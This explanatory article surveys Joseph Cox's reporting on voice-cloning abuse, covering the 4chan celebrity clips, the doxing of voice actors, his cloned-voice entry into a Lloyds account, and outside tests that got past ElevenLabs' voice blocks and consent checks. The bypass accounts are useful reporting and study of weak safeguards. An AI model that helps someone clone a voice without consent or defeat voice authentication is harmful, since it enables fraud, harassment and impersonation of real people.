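# Joseph Cox's reporting on the misuse of voice cloning

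## How voice cloning works and how Joseph Cox came to report on it

Voice cloning software uses a recording of a person to produce new speech in that person's voice. Its ordinary uses include dubbing films into other languages and giving a voice back to people who have lost theirs. It also lets anyone with a recording of a stranger fake that person's speech. Joseph Cox, a technology journalist, was among the first reporters to document how people abused the consumer versions that appeared in early 2023. He reported on it at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, and from August 2023 at 404 Media, a news site he co-founded.

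A synthetic voice is any computer-generated voice, and a cloned voice is a synthetic voice that imitates one real person. People can do plenty of harm with a synthetic voice that resembles no one, so a report of a "fake voice" is not always a report of a clone.

Cox came to the subject from crime reporting. *Joseph Cox*, his speaker biography for the security conference BSidesLV, lists his beat at Motherboard in 2018 as cybersecurity, the digital underground and the surveillance industry, and describes most of his sources for data breach stories as criminal hackers. He was a senior staff writer at Motherboard when he began covering voice cloning. He later founded 404 Media with Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg and Samantha Cole.

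In 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* column of 5 December 2025, Cox wrote that when a new technology launches, he typically thinks of ways people might abuse it and sometimes writes the idea up. His example was a 2023 test in which he used a clone of his own voice to get into his bank account. He took the same approach in a story on OnlyFake, a website that generated photos of fake identity documents. He got one of its images past a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check, as 404 Media recounted on its podcast. A reporter who looks for abuses this way can show that one works long before anyone knows how often it happens.

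### From a recording to a cloned voice

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018) describes a voice cloning system that Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google built from three neural networks, each with a separate task.

The speaker encoder takes a few seconds of someone talking and reduces them to a list of 256 numbers. The list describes how the person sounds and ignores what they said. To learn how to write such descriptions, the network worked through 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people, and its task was to tell whether two utterances came from the same speaker. Training pulled lists from one speaker together and pushed lists from different speakers apart. The measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

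similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.

The synthesizer takes typed text and the list of numbers describing the speaker, and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each frequency from moment to moment. It uses those numbers at every step, so the same sentence produces a different chart for each voice. The vocoder then turns the chart into sound.

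The recording does not need a transcript, and the person does not need to have ever said the words that the cloned voice speaks. No part of the system needs retraining for a new speaker.

Listeners rated the naturalness of the 2018 clones at about 4 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for real speech. The clones were weaker at resembling the person being cloned. For speakers new to the system, Jia and colleagues recorded a similarity score of 3.28 on the cleaner of their two test sets. Two real clips of the same person scored 4.67, and clips of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25. Jia and colleagues named impersonation without consent as a possible misuse and responded by checking that people could easily tell the output from real voices, which was reassuring only as long as the clones stayed mediocre.

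*Voice Cloning*, a survey of the field (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025), distinguishes systems that fine-tune the model for each new speaker from "zero-shot" systems. Fine-tuning is the older method, and it is slower because each voice requires another round of training. Zero-shot systems leave the model unchanged and supply it with a description of the voice when it generates speech, so cloning can be close to instant.

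By January 2023 researchers had taken the zero-shot approach much further. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced VALL-E, which converts speech into a string of codes and predicts the next code much as a language model predicts the next word. The string begins with a sample of the target's voice, and the model continues it, keeping the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room. VALL-E needed a three-second recording, according to *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025).

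### Typing against talking

All of these systems need someone to supply text, but live voice conversion starts with a person speaking. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines voice conversion as changing a speaker's timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable, while preserving the words.

On a phone call, text-to-speech suits a caller who knows in advance what to say, such as someone who plays a threat or faces an automated system that always asks for the same phrase. It works badly when a worried relative asks unexpected questions, because the impostor has to type each answer while the line goes quiet. With live conversion, the impostor just talks, and the software makes the speech sound like the other person's while keeping the impostor's real laughs, interruptions and hesitations.

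The software has to keep up with the speaker. Guo and colleagues reduced the delay to 77 milliseconds. *MeanVC* (2025) describes a system with a total delay of about 212 milliseconds on a single processor core, including 160 milliseconds to collect speech before converting it. *Zero-VC* (2026) presents a system with a built-in wait of 20 milliseconds, not counting computing time. It converts speech about sixteen times faster than real time on a server processor without a graphics card. Delays like these are short enough for a normal conversation.

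Text-to-speech has also become faster, which reduces the contrast somewhat. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a delay of 97 milliseconds between the arrival of text and the first sound from the team's fastest model. Typing is now the slow part, but the team designed the model to take text from a language model, which could write the replies instead of a person.

### How a bank recognises a caller

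Some banks let customers identify themselves on the phone by speaking, a check called voice authentication. When a customer enrols, the system stores a voiceprint, a numerical summary of the voice. On later calls, it makes a new summary from the caller's speech and scores how similar the two are. If the score is high enough, the caller passes the check.

Banks have marketed voice recognition as something close to a fingerprint. In Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, Cox's report on his test, Lloyds Bank in Britain and Chase in the United States each cite more than 100 characteristics, from the use of the mouth and vocal cords to the speed of talking. But a voice is less consistent than a fingerprint. People never say a phrase the same way twice, so the bank has to set the threshold below a perfect match. A stricter threshold lets in fewer strangers but locks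 out more real customers with bad phone lines. Lloyds told customers that its system would recognise them even with a cold or a sore throat, which implies a lenient threshold. Cox's clone failed several times before it passed, which is roughly what one would expect when somebody can adjust a clip and ring again.

Engineers express one side of this trade-off as a false match rate, the share of comparisons in which a system mistakes one person for another. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tightened the permitted rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 in draft guidance on biometric checks in general. This rate normally describes strangers using their own voices. A clone is a deliberate attempt to match one stored voiceprint, so a low rate against strangers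 is weak evidence of how well a system will resist clones.

The encoder at the front of Google's 2018 system was trained to describe voices through speaker verification, the same task a bank's voice check performs. Banks do not publish how their checks compute a score, so outsiders cannot tell how much the two have in common. But a cloning system of this type is designed to preserve the features of a voice that a voice check measures.

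### What changed in January 2023

Criminals appear to have used voice cloning before it was a consumer product. In August 2019 Catherine Stupp reported in the Wall Street Journal that the head of a British energy firm had sent €220,000 to a supplier's account in Hungary after a man he took to be the chief executive of the German parent company phoned and told him to. He thought he recognised his boss's accent and the melody of his voice. The case for calling the voice a clone rests largely on the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which attributed it to AI software.

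A fraud of that kind took some effort to mount, most of which ElevenLabs removed. Piotr Dabkowski, a former machine learning engineer at Google, and Mati Staniszewski, who had worked at the data company Palantir, founded the start-up. It announced a public beta and a $2 million funding round on 23 January 2023, according to Harrison Dupré in *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*. ElevenLabs offered text-to-speech and voice cloning on its website, and suggested using them for newsletters, books and videos. Cox wrote in Vice a week later that cloning a voice required a clean recording of a little over one minute, and that users could sign up quickly and start generating audio. At first they could also do so for free and anonymously, Lajka (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*.

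Cox told The Big Story, a Canadian news podcast, that he and his colleagues had cloned their podcast host's voice one or two years earlier with the software then available, and the result "wasn't great". Other services he tried in early 2023 took six hours to a full day to prepare a voice. Most of them struggled with his British accent, and one quoted him about $2,500 to turn on a British setting. ElevenLabs handled the accent and had his voice ready almost at once, though Cox said he couldn't explain how. The speed would fit a zero-shot system, but that is an outsider's guess.

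Google had cloned voices from seconds of audio in 2018, and the VALL-E paper came out in the same month as the ElevenLabs beta, so the beta was not a scientific first. But it made convincing voice cloning available to people with no technical skill and no budget. It was not the only such tool for long. In February 2023, Lajka reported that the Associated Press had used a free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes.

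Voice cloning now appears to need much less than a minute of clean audio. The Qwen Team's models, which anyone can download, clone a voice from three seconds. In the team's tests, the clones resembled their speakers more closely than ElevenLabs' clones did in all ten languages tested. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) describes listening tests in which two seconds of audio gave a similarity score of 3.87 out of 5, and the gains levelled off at about 4.0 between six and eight seconds.

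More audio still helps some systems, up to a point. *Alania-2* (2026), on a Turkish cloning system, puts the minimum at 3 seconds but recommends 20 to 30. With more than 30 seconds, the system's instant clones got much worse. Background noise 12 decibels below the speech also made the model skip between 29% and 49% of the words. A short voicemail greeting may therefore be enough to clone somebody's voice, while a longer clip from a noisy party may not.

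### Cox's reports

Six of the eight reports listed below draw on three kinds of evidence. Four start from material that Cox found online, usually posted by the abusers themselves. For the bank story, he ran a test. For the most recent, he gained access to criminal sellers. He spent weeks in contact with people who market a face-changing program to scammers, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, and then watched the program turn another man's face into his own during a video call. Of the other two reports, the one on actors' contracts relies on interviews and concerns business practice more than crime, and the one on a senator's questions to banks reports the senator's letters. The first six items below appeared at Motherboard and the last two at 404 Media.

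- 30 January 2023: *AI-Generated Voice Firm Clamps Down After 4chan Makes Celebrity Voices for Abuse*, on clips from the anonymous message board 4chan (found online).
- 7 February 2023: *"Disrespectful to the Craft"*, on clients who ask voice actors to sign away the rights to their voices (interviews).
- 13 February 2023: *Video Game Voice Actors Doxed and Harassed in Targeted AI Voice Attack*, on synthetic voices reading out actors' home addresses (found online, with victims' accounts).
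- Late February 2023: *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, on Lloyds Bank (test).
- 13 April 2023: *A Computer Generated Swatting Service Is Causing Havoc Across America*, on false emergency calls that send armed police to a target (found online).
- May 2023: *Senator Asks Big Banks How They're Going to Stop AI Cloned Voices*, a follow-up to the bank test that lists Cox as its contact (a senator's letters).
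- 28 April 2025: *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here*, on scammers who change face and voice during video calls (videos from a fraud channel on the messaging app Telegram).
- By 13 May 2026: *"HELLO BOSS"*, on Haotian AI, the face-changing program (access to sellers, then a test).

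## The 4chan clips, the doxing of voice actors, and ElevenLabs' controls

ElevenLabs announced its beta on a Monday. By the following Sunday, 29 January 2023, people on 4chan were uploading clips in which imitations of famous voices said vile things. Cox described the clips in Vice the next day. A voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*, one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and one like the cartoon character Rick Sanchez's talked about beating his wife to death. Some of the clips were harmless. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) also reported imitations of the stars of the Harry Potter films and the directors Quentin Tarantino and George Lucas.

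Cox wrote that 4chan members "appear to have used" ElevenLabs, and he was right to hedge given his evidence. One post that collected many of the clips also linked to the company's beta, which shows that the poster knew of the tool but not that any particular clip was made with it. On the Monday, ElevenLabs tweeted about a "crazy weekend" and an "increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", but it named no cases and did not answer Cox's request for comment.

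Better evidence that the clips were made with ElevenLabs' tool emerged within days. Many of the posts mentioned the company, AFP reported, and some users said it had banned them, which suggests they had used it. ElevenLabs then attributed the malicious content to "free anonymous accounts", according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*. Linking the clips as a whole to ElevenLabs now looks sound, though nobody published a clip-by-clip match. Cox didn't say how many clips there were or how many people made them.

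The line under the headline of Vice's *AI-Generated Voice Firm Clamps Down After 4chan Makes Celebrity Voices for Abuse* (2023) left out the article's "appear" and stated as fact that 4chan members used ElevenLabs. Cox's later articles sometimes kept the hedge and sometimes left it out. The headline's "clamps down" was premature more than wrong. The article reported only that the company was considering asking for payment details, asking for full identification, or checking every cloning request by hand. Two days later, Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reported that the company would stop free users from making custom voices.

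### Actors asked to sign away their voices

A week after the 4chan story, Cox published accounts from voice actors and their advocates, who said clients were adding contract clauses that let them synthesise an actor's voice, sometimes for no extra pay. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, called such clauses "very prevalent". He said some actors had signed without noticing them, and others had heard that they would not get the job unless they agreed.

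This is testimony, without figures to support it. Vice quoted no contract, and SungWon Cho, a game and animation actor, said he had not seen an increase but had heard about one from his peers. The interviews are more useful on what actors stood to lose. Sarah Elmaleh, who has worked on Fortnite, pointed out that an actor in a recording booth can refuse to read a line. A client with the right to clone her voice can generate the line by typing it. Fryda Wolff, who has appeared in Apex Legends, worried that studios would get more performances out of her voice without paying her or telling her agent.

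SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, told Cox that such language is void until the client has negotiated terms with the union. That is little help to non-members, and Friedlander expected the first losses to be among people who do voice work alongside a day job.

Mati Staniszewski of ElevenLabs instead saw a partnership in which actors would license their voices to many projects at once and collect royalties. He said a few dozen had already contacted the company about it. When Cox asked to meet one, Staniszewski pointed him to Lance Blair, a non-union actor. Blair said he shared his colleagues' concerns, and his quoted reasons for using the technology were unrelated to royalties. He used it to hear himself as others hear him and to try out different readings of a text.

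### Home addresses in synthetic voices

Cox's next report was about actors who had not agreed to have their voices cloned. Four actors who had worked on video games told him that Twitter accounts had targeted them using their home addresses. In clips imitating an actor called Abbey and at least three others, a synthetic voice read out the victim's address, followed by racist and homophobic abuse.

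One victim, Tom, thought the posts were meant to bait actors who had criticised AI in public. Twitter removed one tweet and suspended one profile, but left other posts up. Tom told Vice that Twitter's support system had found nothing wrong with the tweet about him. Cox had better evidence for this story than for the 4chan one: the posts, accounts from the people they targeted, and copies of messages ElevenLabs had sent to the victims.

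Cox presented the campaign as a sign that the danger had spread from celebrities to anyone with recordings online, such as podcasters and streamers. That seems right, but much of the harm came from revealing the victims' addresses, which a stock voice could also have read out. With cloned voices, the harassers could make the victims appear to say slurs.

Some of the tweets named ElevenLabs as the source of the audio. The company denied this in direct messages to the victims. It said it suspected "an organized smear campaign" following its new controls. ElevenLabs did acknowledge that its software had produced another clip shared by the doxing accounts, a video with a voice in the style of Agent 47, the assassin in the Hitman games. "We have the IP address of that person," it wrote to Abbey. Its spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *Voice Actors Say AI Is Being Used to Fuel a Nightmarish Harassment*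 that all but one of the clips people had flagged came from other platforms.

The denial is plausible because trolls lie about their tools and other voice-cloning sites existed. Tom Schalk, one of the victims, told Gizmodo that his clip "didn't exactly sound like me". A weaker tool could explain that, but so could a poor recording or hasty work. Schalk also suspected a smear campaign, but against the actors.

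Cox corrected this point in an update at the end of his bank article in Vice, which states that the attackers used ElevenLabs' technology, but not to read out the addresses. There is little published evidence for either claim. Only the company's word supports the claim that its technology did not produce the doxing audio. The public record shows that the attackers' accounts shared the Agent 47 clip, but not that the attackers made it. The body of the article is more careful and attributes each claim to whoever made it.

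In February 2023, nobody outside ElevenLabs could have checked its tracing claim. When the company finds an account, it has evidence to show and police can ask for the details, but when it finds nothing, outsiders have only its assurance that it looked in the right place and that its records were complete. ElevenLabs may have searched its logs for the addresses, which would have been a good test, but the messages Cox quoted do not explain its method.

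### Payment, tracing and a detection tool

ElevenLabs' first control was to move voice cloning to its paid tiers, leaving free users with text-to-speech in stock voices. It was also banning accounts that made harmful content. According to PC Gamer, the company conceded that charging "won't always prevent abuse" but argued that it made users less anonymous and so more likely to think twice. Charging may deter casual misuse, but it is less of an obstacle to a fraudster with a stolen card. The restriction also did not apply to everyone immediately, since Cox made the clone for his bank test that month without giving payment details or identification.

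The company's main assurance was tracing, but Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lajka that by then "the damage is done." He gave the example of a fake recording of a chief executive saying that profits are down, which could move the stock market. Finding the culprit a week later would not recover investors' losses. Farid also objected to what he saw as the industry's habit of releasing such tools online first and then seeing what happened.

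Lajka raised a different problem, that free, open-source software could already do the same job without a paywall. ElevenLabs has drawn the opposite lesson from open models, saying that an organisation can build and enforce controls that such models often lack. Both points seem correct, since a company can police its own service, but some of the people it turns away will go elsewhere. If ElevenLabs was telling the truth about the doxing audio, the harassers had already gone elsewhere.

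The company had promised a public detection tool for the week after the 4chan clips but did not release one until June 2023. Anyone can upload a recording to the tool, called the AI Speech Classifier, and get the probability that ElevenLabs' software generated it. At launch, the company said the tool was more than 99% accurate on unmodified files and more than 90% accurate on files with compression or added echo, and that accuracy fell further with more processing.

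ElevenLabs later published two more informative figures for unmodified files. The tool caught 80% of ElevenLabs clips (its recall), and 99% of the clips it flagged came from ElevenLabs (its precision). A match is therefore good evidence that the company's software made a clip, but the lack of a match is weak evidence that it did not, because the tool misses one ElevenLabs clip in five. To back up the denial of February 2023, an outsider would have needed the tool to show reliably that a clip did not come from ElevenLabs. In August 2025 the tool's page, ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier*, also warned that the tool did not reliably recognise speech from the company's v3 model.

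### The fake Biden robocall

In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which a voice like President Joe Biden's urged them to skip the state's primary and save their votes for November. This time outsiders had the recording and could test it with the company's tool.

Reporters at Bloomberg ran the audio through the classifier, which gave a 2% likelihood that it was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, then removed the background noise and silence, cut the rest into 155 segments of 250 milliseconds, and compared them with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems. It concluded that ElevenLabs' technology had almost certainly produced the voice. When the reporters ran Pindrop's cleaned-up version through the classifier, the likelihood rose to 84%, according to Murphy, Metz and Bergen's *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup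 ElevenLabs … to ban account* (2024). The only available files were recordings of a phone call, which had lost much of the detail the classifier relies on. Anyone who records a suspicious call will have the same kind of file, and usually no forensics firm to clean it up.

ElevenLabs would not discuss the case. A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that the company had learned of Pindrop's findings and suspended the user's account after tracing the clip. If so, this is stronger evidence for the tracing claim than anything from 2023, because ElevenLabs traced a clip that outsiders had examined back to an account. But it did so after the call had gone out, which was Farid's complaint.

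Staniszewski had told the reporters a week earlier that 99% of the uses the company saw were "in a positive realm". Five of his 40 staff worked on moderation. The company also said its platform had generated more than 100 years of audio in the past twelve months. The 99% figure may well be accurate, but there could still be a great deal of abuse. If the remaining 1% of uses accounted for 1% of the audio, that would be more than a year of continuous speech, while Pindrop's segments of the robocall add up to less than 40 seconds.

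The call prompted US regulators to act against AI voices in scam robocalls. At the time, ElevenLabs allowed clones of public figures if listeners could clearly tell that they were parody. In February 2024 it changed its policy on impersonating them, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. ElevenLabs announced a new "no-go voices" safeguard meant to detect and block clones of candidates in presidential and prime ministerial elections, starting with the United States and Britain.

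### Outside tests

Emanuel Maiberg, Cox's colleague at 404 Media, tested the block in March 2024 and got round it. With an account that cost an introductory $1 a month, he could make cloned voices of Biden and the singer Taylor Swift say anything he typed, as he reported in *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*. His test shows that the block can fail, but not how often it works against people who try less hard.

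The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that wants binding rules for AI companies, published test results two months later. Its researchers tried to make six popular tools produce five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians, or 40 tests per tool and 240 in all. The statements included admissions of election fraud and appeals not to vote. A test counted as a safety failure if the tool produced a convincing clip in a recognisable voice, and 193 of the 240 tests were failures.

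| Tool | Convincing clip | Blocked | Unconvincing clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |

ElevenLabs stopped all 25 attempts on the five American and British politicians and none of the 15 on the three from the European Union. Its list of blocked voices covered the first group but not the second. The researchers describe workarounds only for other companies' tools, so their result does not contradict Maiberg's. The block on Biden's voice stopped an ordinary attempt to clone it but not a deliberate effort to get around the block. ElevenLabs still did much better than the other five tools, which produced convincing clips in 179 of 200 tests.

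Most people are not on any such list. To see how well they are protected, Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, tried in March 2025 to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six products lacked basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. The four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, and their only consent check was a tick box or similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

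The other two, Resemble AI and Descript, required more. NBC Miami reported that the testers easily got round Resemble AI's check and found Descript's somewhat effective. This is probably why Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* reported that five products had easily bypassed safeguards. The study was small and relied partly on the companies' own accounts, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* noted that not all of them replied. But a small sample is enough to show that a product requires only a ticked box.

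ElevenLabs came first in a test with politicians' voices but was in the bottom group in a test with an ordinary person's. In public prominence, the voice actors of 2023 were much closer to the Consumer Reports employee than to Biden. In its reply, ElevenLabs listed customer screening, blocks on the voices of hundreds of public figures, and a consent check that it calls voice CAPTCHA. Only the consent check is meant to establish whether an ordinary person has agreed to have their voice cloned, and a safety page from August 2025 described it as a feature of the company's "high-fidelity" cloning tool.

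### The controls in 2026

The list of blocked voices has grown. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections*, published in July 2026, describes the list as covering public officials, celebrities and other widely recognised people. It also explains how the consent check works. The user reads out a newly generated script, and the software compares that live recording with the uploaded sample, so someone who uploads a stranger's voice should fail.

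How much verification protects ordinary people depends on where ElevenLabs applies it. *Safety*, the company's current overview, mentions verification for Professional Voice Cloning, its high-end product, but no similar check for quicker clones. ElevenLabs also acknowledges there that "no safety system is perfect".

Some of the other controls apply regardless of whose voice is used. Automated systems look for hate speech, scams and other banned content and can block some of it before the software generates any audio. In principle, this could have caught the abuse in the doxing clips. People can also report unauthorized use of their voice through ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*. Since October 2026, the policy has also treated failed attempts to break the rules as violations.

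In June 2026 the company also began adding SynthID, an inaudible watermark from Google DeepMind, to its audio (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*). Because the watermark is added deliberately, it should be easier to detect than the incidental traces that the older classifier uses to infer a clip's origin. But it doesn't help with clips made before June or with another company's tool.

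These are the company's own descriptions, and the most recent outside test was of a competitor, Speechify. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America published a draft complaint against Speechify, which law students at the University of California, Los Angeles had prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint is an advocacy document, but it is based on concrete tests. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, bypassed the consent check, and had synthetic voices read scripts from known scams, including a grandchild's plea for bail money. According to the *Draft Complaint* (2026), they also cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had it repeat the New Hampshire robocall, two and a half years after the original.

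## The test on a Lloyds Bank account and the questions put to banks

On Wednesday 22 February 2023 Cox phoned the automated line of his own bank, Lloyds. The system asked why he was calling, and he played a clip from his laptop of his cloned voice saying "check my balance". It asked for his date of birth, which he typed in. It then told him to say "my voice is my password", and he played a second clip. After a few seconds it thanked him and gave him access to his balance and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

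Cox made the clone for free by recording about five minutes of himself reading from Europe's data protection law and uploading the audio to ElevenLabs. The company's new controls did not apply to him, and he wrote in Vice that this may have been because he had opened his account before they were introduced.

Cox demonstrated a breach of privacy. He did not try to steal anything, and it is unclear whether he could have. He told The Big Story he believed Lloyds might want a further check, perhaps by a member of staff, before it moved money. The breach could still help a thief, since a caller who claims to be from the bank is more convincing if he can list the customer's latest payments.

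### One success and an unknown number of failures

The test showed that a clone from a free consumer tool could pass this check at Lloyds. This mattered because the bank was telling customers that their voices were as unique as fingerprints. But nobody can work out a success rate from the test, because Cox did not publish the number of earlier failures. He wrote of "multiple" failures in Vice and spoke of "a couple" on the podcast.

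The number matters because a weak clone can get through if the caller has enough tries. If each try has a chance *p* of passing, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In an invented example, a clone has a 20% chance of passing the check on each try. If the tries are independent, its chance of passing at least once is 49% in three tries and about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) in five. Real tries are not independent. A caller who adjusts the clip after each failure may do better, while a clone that misses an important feature of the voice may fail every time. Limiting attempts is still an easy way for a bank to make its check harder to beat, though customers with bad phone lines then have to prove their identity some other way.

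Cox also had advantages that a stranger would lack, since he knew the account holder's date of birth and could record clean audio for the clone. He didn't think lacking either would delay a fraudster for long. Dates of birth turn up in data breaches and in Facebook birthday greetings, and he said it would be "trivial" to clone a podcast host's voice. He suggested that a fraudster could phone people who have no recordings online and keep them talking for five minutes, though he had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

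A reporter who breaks into his own account also cannot test all of a bank's defences. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* noted that data on a caller's location might catch many frauds, but not one carried out by the account's owner. Apart from the voice, Cox's call may have looked normal to Lloyds.

### The case for keeping voice checks

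Cox sent Lloyds his video of the call. The bank replied that Voice ID was optional, and more secure than "traditional knowledge-based authentication methods", such as passwords and security questions. It said it protected accounts with several layers of security. It also said that Voice ID had significantly reduced phone-banking fraud, and that it had seen no case of a fraudster using a synthetic voice against its customers. Lloyds said it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices, but that criminals found other methods more attractive.

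This is a serious defence, because a voice check should be compared with whatever the bank would use instead, and fraudsters often trick people into giving away passwords and security answers. Lloyds gave no figures, but HSBC UK (2021) had published some for its own Voice ID, which then had more than 2.8 million active users. The bank said the system had stopped telephone fraudsters from taking almost £249 million in a year, and that the rate of attempted fraud had halved. Those figures predate cheap voice cloning, so they are evidence that voice checks work against people who steal or guess personal details, but they don't show how well the checks work against clones.

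The absence of known cases at Lloyds is harder to interpret. When a cloned voice passes the check, the caller appears to be an ordinary customer, so the bank learns of the fraud only if something else reveals it. Lloyds would probably have heard if fraudsters had used clones to empty many accounts, because customers usually notice missing money. But a fraudster who only looked at a balance might well go unnoticed.

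Rachel Tobac, chief executive of SocialProof Security, which specialises in how attackers trick people, wanted organisations to drop voice authentication as soon as possible. She pointed out that an attacker can clone a voice without ever interacting with its owner. She recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one kind of proof of identity.

Cox wrote that most customers were probably still better off with the voice check if it protected them from common frauds such as phishing, though this might not hold for public figures. On the podcast, he added that text-message codes and apps also had problems, and that a system which worked for 99% of people, or even 90%, protected a great many.

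He was right to compare the alternatives, but the size of the banks can also count against his argument, since one percent of HSBC UK's 2.8 million users is 28,000 people. He also made his judgement when cloning a voice took minutes of clean audio, and some systems now need only a few seconds. A bank can keep the voice check but require more than that and a date of birth to let anyone in, which would meet much of Tobac's objection.

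### Other reporters, and a twin

In March 2023 a reporter at Guardian Australia repeated the experiment on a government account, and a clone trained on four minutes of speech got past the voice recognition system. The Australian Taxation Office and Centrelink, the country's welfare service, both used that system. The agency responsible for Centrelink said the system included liveness detection, meant to distinguish a live speaker from a recording. Nuance, the supplier, referred the Guardian to a blog post claiming 86% to 99% accuracy at detecting synthetic voices. If that means the share of synthetic voices caught, about one in seven would get through at the lower figure. According to Biometric Update, the Guardian did not report the number of attempts or name the cloning tool.

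Joanna Stern, a Wall Street Journal columnist, reported in April that an ElevenLabs clone of her voice had fooled her bank's credit card line. It also fooled her family, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023).

The BBC had beaten a voice check in 2017 without any AI. Dan Simmons, a reporter on its technology programme Click, enrolled in HSBC's Voice ID, and his non-identical twin Joe phoned the bank and imitated him. Joe got in on the eighth attempt. He could not withdraw money, but he could see balances and transactions and move money between the accounts, as described in IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*.

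HSBC responded by limiting callers to three attempts. Joe had passed once in eight tries, a rate of 12.5%. At that rate, three attempts would still have let him in about a third of the time, though eight tries are too few to estimate the rate reliably. HSBC also said that voice recognition had cut telephone fraud significantly and was more secure than PINs and passwords. Lloyds told Cox something similar six years later.

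All of these reporters succeeded, but a reporter whose clone never passed a voice check would have no story to publish, so nobody knows how many others tried and gave up.

### Senator Brown's letters

Cox had tested a British bank, but he sent his video to a US financial regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It replied that companies were "on notice that they'll be held accountable for shoddy practices", but did not say whether it considered voice authentication a shoddy practice.

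On 4 May 2023 Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate's banking committee, wrote to the chief executives of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab and TD Bank. Cox's article is the first source cited in the letter to TD Bank (Senate Banking Committee, 2023). Brown also cited the Guardian, Stern and the BBC's report on the twins.

Brown made the test sound smoother than it was. He wrote that the reporter had made the clips needed to "easily access a bank account", but he left out the failures. He also wrote that a clip had fooled the bank's "fraud detection system", though Cox had reported only that it passed the voice check.

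Brown gave the banks two weeks to answer. He asked what a caller could access after passing the voice check, who supplied the software, how often each bank reviewed it, and what the bank was doing about AI. (Vice reported that he also asked how often customers used the check, but that was not one of his questions.) Many of his other questions were about privacy, such as where the banks stored voice data and whether they used it to train their tools. He did not ask how many accounts impostors had broken into, or how often clones passed in the banks' own tests. Those figures would have helped most in judging whether Lloyds or Tobac was right.

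On 6 July Brown and three fellow Democrats, Bob Menendez, Jack Reed and Tina Smith, wrote to Rohit Chopra, the director of the CFPB, that the banks' replies showed no "uniform and robust approach" to AI-driven threats. Their account of the replies is one sentence long. The text, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown, Colleagues Urge CFPB to Protect Consumers from Scams Using AI*, does not identify which banks had weak defences or quote any of them, so the quality of the answers may have varied widely between banks.

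The senators asked the CFPB to review the risks and use its existing powers. Biometric Update observed that they requested no specific actions. Much of their letter was about scams that target people, and one paragraph covered the banks' own systems. Neither letter required a bank to change anything, and most of the six still appear to use voice authentication.

### Voice authentication in 2026

At least four of the banks that Brown wrote to still had web pages in mid-2026 offering voice verification. Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* describes it as available to most customers, who do not need to sign up because the bank can create a voiceprint during an ordinary call. TD Bank's *Security Center* recommends enrolling in VoicePrint and changing passwords often. Wells Fargo's *Voice Verification* invites customers to enrol through its military banking line. The evidence for Schwab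 is weaker because the text of Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* dates from 2014, but PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey* listed Schwab in 2026 among the firms using voice tools to verify identity. Vanguard and Fidelity offer voice checks too.

Some of these companies reassure customers about the wrong danger. TD Bank says a voiceprint is not something that can be stolen, and Fidelity says a voiceprint "cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere". Both claims may be true of the record that the company stores, but a fraudster needs only a recording of the customer talking to make a clone.

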